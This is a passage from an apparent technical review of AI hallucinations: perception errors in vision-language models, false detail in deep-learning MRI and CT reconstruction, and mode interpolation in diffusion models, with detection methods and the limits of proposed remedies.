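Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2, which was one of the models tested, classified the causes, but Gemini 4 Carbon arrived at almost the same share for perception (72%). *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

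More reasoning helped far less with images than with text. Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased the chance of getting all 16 answers right, averaged over the 18 models, by 28.5 percentage points on questions with strict rules for the answer, 5.7 points on reading text in images, and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Carbon went from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and symbols but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

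These failure rates don't apply to everyday photographs, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong, and most of the images came from Gemini. The selection also makes progress look faster than it was. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.1% on vision and Gemini 4 Neon scored 77.3%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was on the panel, so some of the questions are in the test because it failed them.

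The models often gave wrong answers without signalling doubt. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the failed cases examined, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful sign that a model has misread the image.

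## False detail in reconstructed and generated images

A reader can check a vision-language model's description of a photograph against the photograph, but that doesn't help when the false detail is in the image itself. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, show a CT image that a neural network produced from a low-resolution version. The image has two loops of bowel where the patient has one, and a plaque-like structure that the patient doesn't have. Both errors look like ordinary anatomy and become clear only in a close comparison with the normal-resolution scan.

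### Why reconstruction invites invention

A scanner doesn't record an image directly. If $x$ is the image, written as a list of pixel values, the scanner records

$$y=Ax+\text{noise},$$

where the matrix $A$ describes how the machine turns an image into measurements. In MRI, each measurement gives the strength of one spatial frequency, a pattern of stripes with a particular width and direction. A complete scan is slow, so hospitals often record only part of the data and have software work out $x$ from $y$, which is called an inverse problem. According to Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, deep learning speeds up brain scans by a factor of four to ten.

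With so little data, many images fit the measurements. Suppose an image has two pixels and the scanner measures only their sum, which is 4. The images (1, 3) and (2, 2) both fit, and so does any other pair that adds up to 4. The network's output then depends on its training images. If they were mostly uniform, it will produce (2, 2), which leaves out the bright spot of a patient whose true image is (1, 3). If most of them had a brighter second pixel, it will produce (1, 3), which adds a false bright spot for a patient whose true image is (2, 2). Checking the output against the measurement wouldn't catch either error, because both images add up to 4.

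Linear algebra splits any image into a part that the scanner measures and a part that it doesn't:

$$x=A^+Ax+(I-A^+A)x .$$

Here $A^+$ is the pseudoinverse of $A$, which turns measurements back into an image without adding anything they don't contain. For (1, 3), the measured part is (2, 2) and the unmeasured part is (−1, 1). The values in the unmeasured part add up to zero, so the scanner doesn't detect it. The null space of $A$ is the set of all images the scanner can't detect. The less data a scan records, the larger the null space, and the more of the image has to come from something other than the measurements.

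### Hallucination maps

*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) uses this split to define two hallucination maps. The first compares the measured part of a reconstruction with $A^+y$, the image the data support. The second compares the unmeasured part with that of the true image. If the truth is (2, 2) and the reconstruction is (1, 3), the second map is (−1, 1). An ordinary error map is the same here, but in a real scan it would also include errors from noise and from an inaccurate model of the scanner.

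The definition misses some lost details. It sets the second map to zero wherever the unmeasured part of the reconstruction is zero, because the method has added nothing of its own there. Reconstructing (1, 3) as (2, 2) therefore gives an empty map, even though the bright spot is gone. The second map also requires the true image, so researchers can compute it in a simulation but not for a patient who had only the fast scan.

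Kc and colleagues add that developers may not know the matrix $A$ for a commercial scanner. Their own method, sFRC, needs only the reconstruction and a full scan of the same patient. It compares the two images one small patch at a time and flags a patch if they stop matching at too low a spatial frequency. Experts can set the cutoff by marking known hallucinations. Because sFRC needs a full scan, it can be used to test software before hospitals use it, but not to warn radiologists.

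### Patients and scanners unlike the training data

Bhadra and colleagues also measured the effect of distribution shift. They simulated MRI scans that recorded a third of the data, and trained a U-Net, a common type of image network, on 2,500 images of adult brains. They tested it on 69 adult images and on 69 images, taken with different scanners, from a dataset about epilepsy surgery in children. They compared it with two methods that don't learn from training images. The table gives the median structural similarity (SSIM) to the true image within the regions that each method's hallucination maps highlighted. An SSIM of 1 means the images are identical there.

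| Method | Adult brains | Children's brains |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total variation, which favors smooth areas with sharp edges | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior, an untrained network fitted to each scan | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net's large advantage disappeared on the children's images, where it also produced distinct false structures that the other methods did not. The patients' age, their surgery and the scanner all changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered.

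A rare disease can cause the same problem on a familiar scanner. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) cites a network that converted one type of MRI image into another and added tumors that were not in the original. The paper warns readers to expect hallucinations when the training data lack the patient's disease.

### Small changes with large effects

Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known early warning about these networks in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, which reports three tests on six networks for MRI and CT.

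In the first test, a program searched for a tiny change to the image that would alter the reconstruction as much as possible. Almost invisible changes caused severe artifacts in several networks' reconstructions, and some were hard to recognize as false. The same changes had little effect on conventional methods.

For the second test, the researchers added letters and playing-card symbols to the images as stand-ins for small details such as a tumor. A CT network whose training images contained only ellipses lost all of them. Another network, Deep MRI, preserved them well, although it had done badly on the first test. The third test gave the networks more measurements than they were trained for. Of the five networks that allowed this, three produced worse images, one stopped improving and one got better.

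A program had searched for these worst cases, and Antun and colleagues accepted that such errors might be rare in practice. The networks are also old, but Buğday et al. (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, found the same weakness when they attacked a U-Net and E2E-VarNet, two networks that perform well on current MRI data.

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that better networks can't remove the problem entirely. If the only possible images are (1, 3) and (2, 2), which are $\sqrt 2$ apart, any single answer must be at least $\sqrt 2/2\approx 0.71$ away from one of them. The halfway image (1.5, 2.5) has the smallest worst-case error, but it is never correct. Iagaru and colleagues estimate limits of this kind for real scanners without using the true image.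 They also prove that a method will hallucinate small details if its output changes too little when the noise changes. Making a network more stable may therefore make it hallucinate more.

### Tests with radiologists

Developers usually score reconstructions by their average pixel error, often as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. Mai and colleagues calculated how little this score depends on a single lesion. If the lesion fills a share $f$ of the volume, and the squared error there is $r$ times the error elsewhere, the score changes by

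$$10\log_{10}\bigl(1+f(r-1)\bigr).$$

Erasing a small stroke of 100 mm³, nearly 6 mm across, from an image of a 1.4-liter brain changes the score by only about 0.03 decibels, even if the error there becomes 100 times the background error. That difference is too small to notice when choosing between two methods.

Few researchers have checked how well such scores agree with radiologists' judgments. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and found only 18 that recorded both on the same data, none of which reported a correlation between them. The true counts may be higher, because the reviewers took most of the labels from titles and abstracts. None of the studies used a model observer, a program that tries to detect a specified feature in the images. However, the search didn't include that term, and *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction*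 (2026) does use one.

When radiologists compare fast and slow scans, the results are mostly reassuring. In one study that Mai and colleagues describe, two neuroradiologists compared a two-minute protocol with a ten-minute one in 66 examinations and agreed on the main diagnosis in 65. In the other case, a spot that might have been a recent stroke was harder to see on the fast scan. The fast scan also used thicker slices, so the software may not be the cause.

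Another clinical study, quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, tested a deep learning program called Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% of them contained new artifacts. In two patients, bright areas in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease until other scans ruled it out. The 84.8% includes all new artifacts, many of which don't look like anatomy, so Iagaru and colleagues go too far when they take the study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, consider invented and vanished lesions probably rare at the recommended speeds, but they call the question poorly investigated, and neither group has a measured hallucination rate.

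Many reader studies couldn't provide one, because of how they were designed:

- In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, a neuroradiologist rated scans of 80 people. Brain structures got an average of 4.8 on the standard images and 4.9 on images from half the data. These ratings measure how clear a structure looks, not whether it is real.
- *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* compared two deep learning methods for showing tiny brain bleeds. All three readers preferred the overall quality of the newer method, although one of them found significantly more artifacts in it.
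- *Deep learning and conventional hip MRI* checked scans against what surgeons saw inside the joint, which is a much better test. But 31 of the 32 patients had a tear in the labrum, the rim of cartilage around the socket, so the study could say very little about false tears.
- *Neural Discrete Representation Learning for Sparse-View CBCT Reconstruction* (2025) had 11 physicians judge whether CT images were authentic. Software had made some of them from a sixth of the usual views. An image can pass this test and still contain a hallucination, since hallucinations look authentic too.

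Physicians have a limited ability to spot artificial images. Hall (2026) reports in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?* that only 7 of 17 radiologists recognized X-rays generated by GPT-4o as artificial when they didn't know the study's purpose.

### Generated images that fall between the training examples

An X-ray that a model generates from scratch doesn't show a real patient, so it can't misrepresent one. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a narrower definition, in which a hallucination is a sample that would practically never occur in the distribution the training data came from.

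A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each step, using an estimate of the score function, $\nabla_x\log p(x)$, which points from any image toward more probable ones. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05. For these data, the true score is about −189 at 1.49, which pushes a sample toward 1, and about +189 at 1.51, which pushes it toward 2. A neural network has trouble learning such a sudden jump. It learns a smoother curve that pushes samples only weakly near 1.5, so some end up between the clusters.

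Aithal and colleagues call this mode interpolation, where a mode is one of the clusters. When they replaced the network's score with the true score, no samples landed in the gaps between clusters. This is strong evidence that smoothing causes the problem in this simple case. Interpolation also became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps and wider gaps.

Mode interpolation also seems to happen with images. In one dataset, every image had at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5% of the generated images had two of the same shape. The model did the blending in its internal representation rather than pixel by pixel. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands produced some with six to eight fingers. Mode interpolation is a plausible explanation for the extra fingers, but a weaker one than for the numbers, because nobody knows the true score function for hands.

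These samples can often be detected while the model is generating them. At each step $t$, the model predicts the finished image, $\hat x_0^{(t)}$. The predictions soon settle down for a normal sample but keep changing for a hallucinated one. The detector is their variance over a chosen range of $n$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\bigl(\hat x_0^{(t)}-\bar x_0\bigr)^2,$$

where $\bar x_0$ is the average prediction.

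| Data | Hallucinations removed | Normal samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in three clusters | 95% | 98% |
| Points in 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

If 5% of the shape images are hallucinated, half of the images that the detector removes will be normal. Losing those normal images matters little when a developer can generate more. The result for hands is less certain because it comes from about 130 images, only 40 of them hallucinated.

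Later papers mostly accept this explanation and try to fix the cause. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) compares two common sampling methods. DDPM adds fresh noise at each step, which can move a sample out of the gap between two modes. DDIM doesn't add this noise, so its samples are more likely to stay in the gap. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) and *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (2026) propose methods that make the learned score change more steeply. Score-Control reduces hallucinations without eliminating them, and according to the paper, there is still no reliable way to measure them in natural images.

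Removing all interpolation would also be a mistake. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that users sometimes want to combine attributes that never appear together in the training data.

### What the remedies guarantee

The most direct remedy for reconstruction is to force the image to agree with the measurements. After the network produces $\hat x$, the software replaces it with

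$$\hat x+A^+(y-A\hat x).$$

Suppose the measured sum of two pixels is 4 but the network produces (1, 5). The correction subtracts 1 from each pixel and gives (0, 4), which fits the data exactly. But the true image may be (2, 2), because the correction changes only the sum and leaves the difference between the pixels unchanged. An image can therefore fit the data and still contain hallucinations. Enforcing exact agreement also copies measurement noise into the image, so some methods require only approximate agreement.

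Uncertainty maps are meant to show which parts of an image the measurements don't determine. The software generates several reconstructions from the same data and marks the pixels that vary most. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests giving radiologists such maps along with the image. If the reconstructions are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), the map correctly shows that the data don't determine the pixel values. But if every training image was uniform, all the reconstructions will be (2, 2), and the map will show no uncertainty even when the patient's true image is (1, 3). An uncertainty map is therefore reliable only if the model has learned the right range of possible images. Semantic entropy fails in the same way when a language model repeats one wrong answer.

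Iagaru and colleagues can calculate a guaranteed maximum size for the false details that any method transfers into an image, as long as the method's images are realistic and fit the measurements. However, someone must first specify the set of realistic images, and the guarantee doesn't cover a patient whose lesion is missing from that set.

Conformal methods can put an error range around each pixel. Using full scans of earlier patients, a developer widens the ranges until, on average, at least 95% of a new patient's true pixel values will fall inside them. As with conformal abstention, this holds only if the new patients are exchangeable with the earlier ones, so a new scanner can invalidate this guarantee. Even when the guarantee holds, the ranges can miss a small lesion. In an image of 320 by 320 pixels, 5% is 5,120 pixels, so the true values of every pixel in a 100-pixel lesion could fall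 outside their ranges. A bound on missed lesions would be more useful, but developers would need raw scanner data from patients with those lesions to calibrate it. For acute strokes and brain hemorrhages, Mai and colleagues found no named dataset that provides such data.
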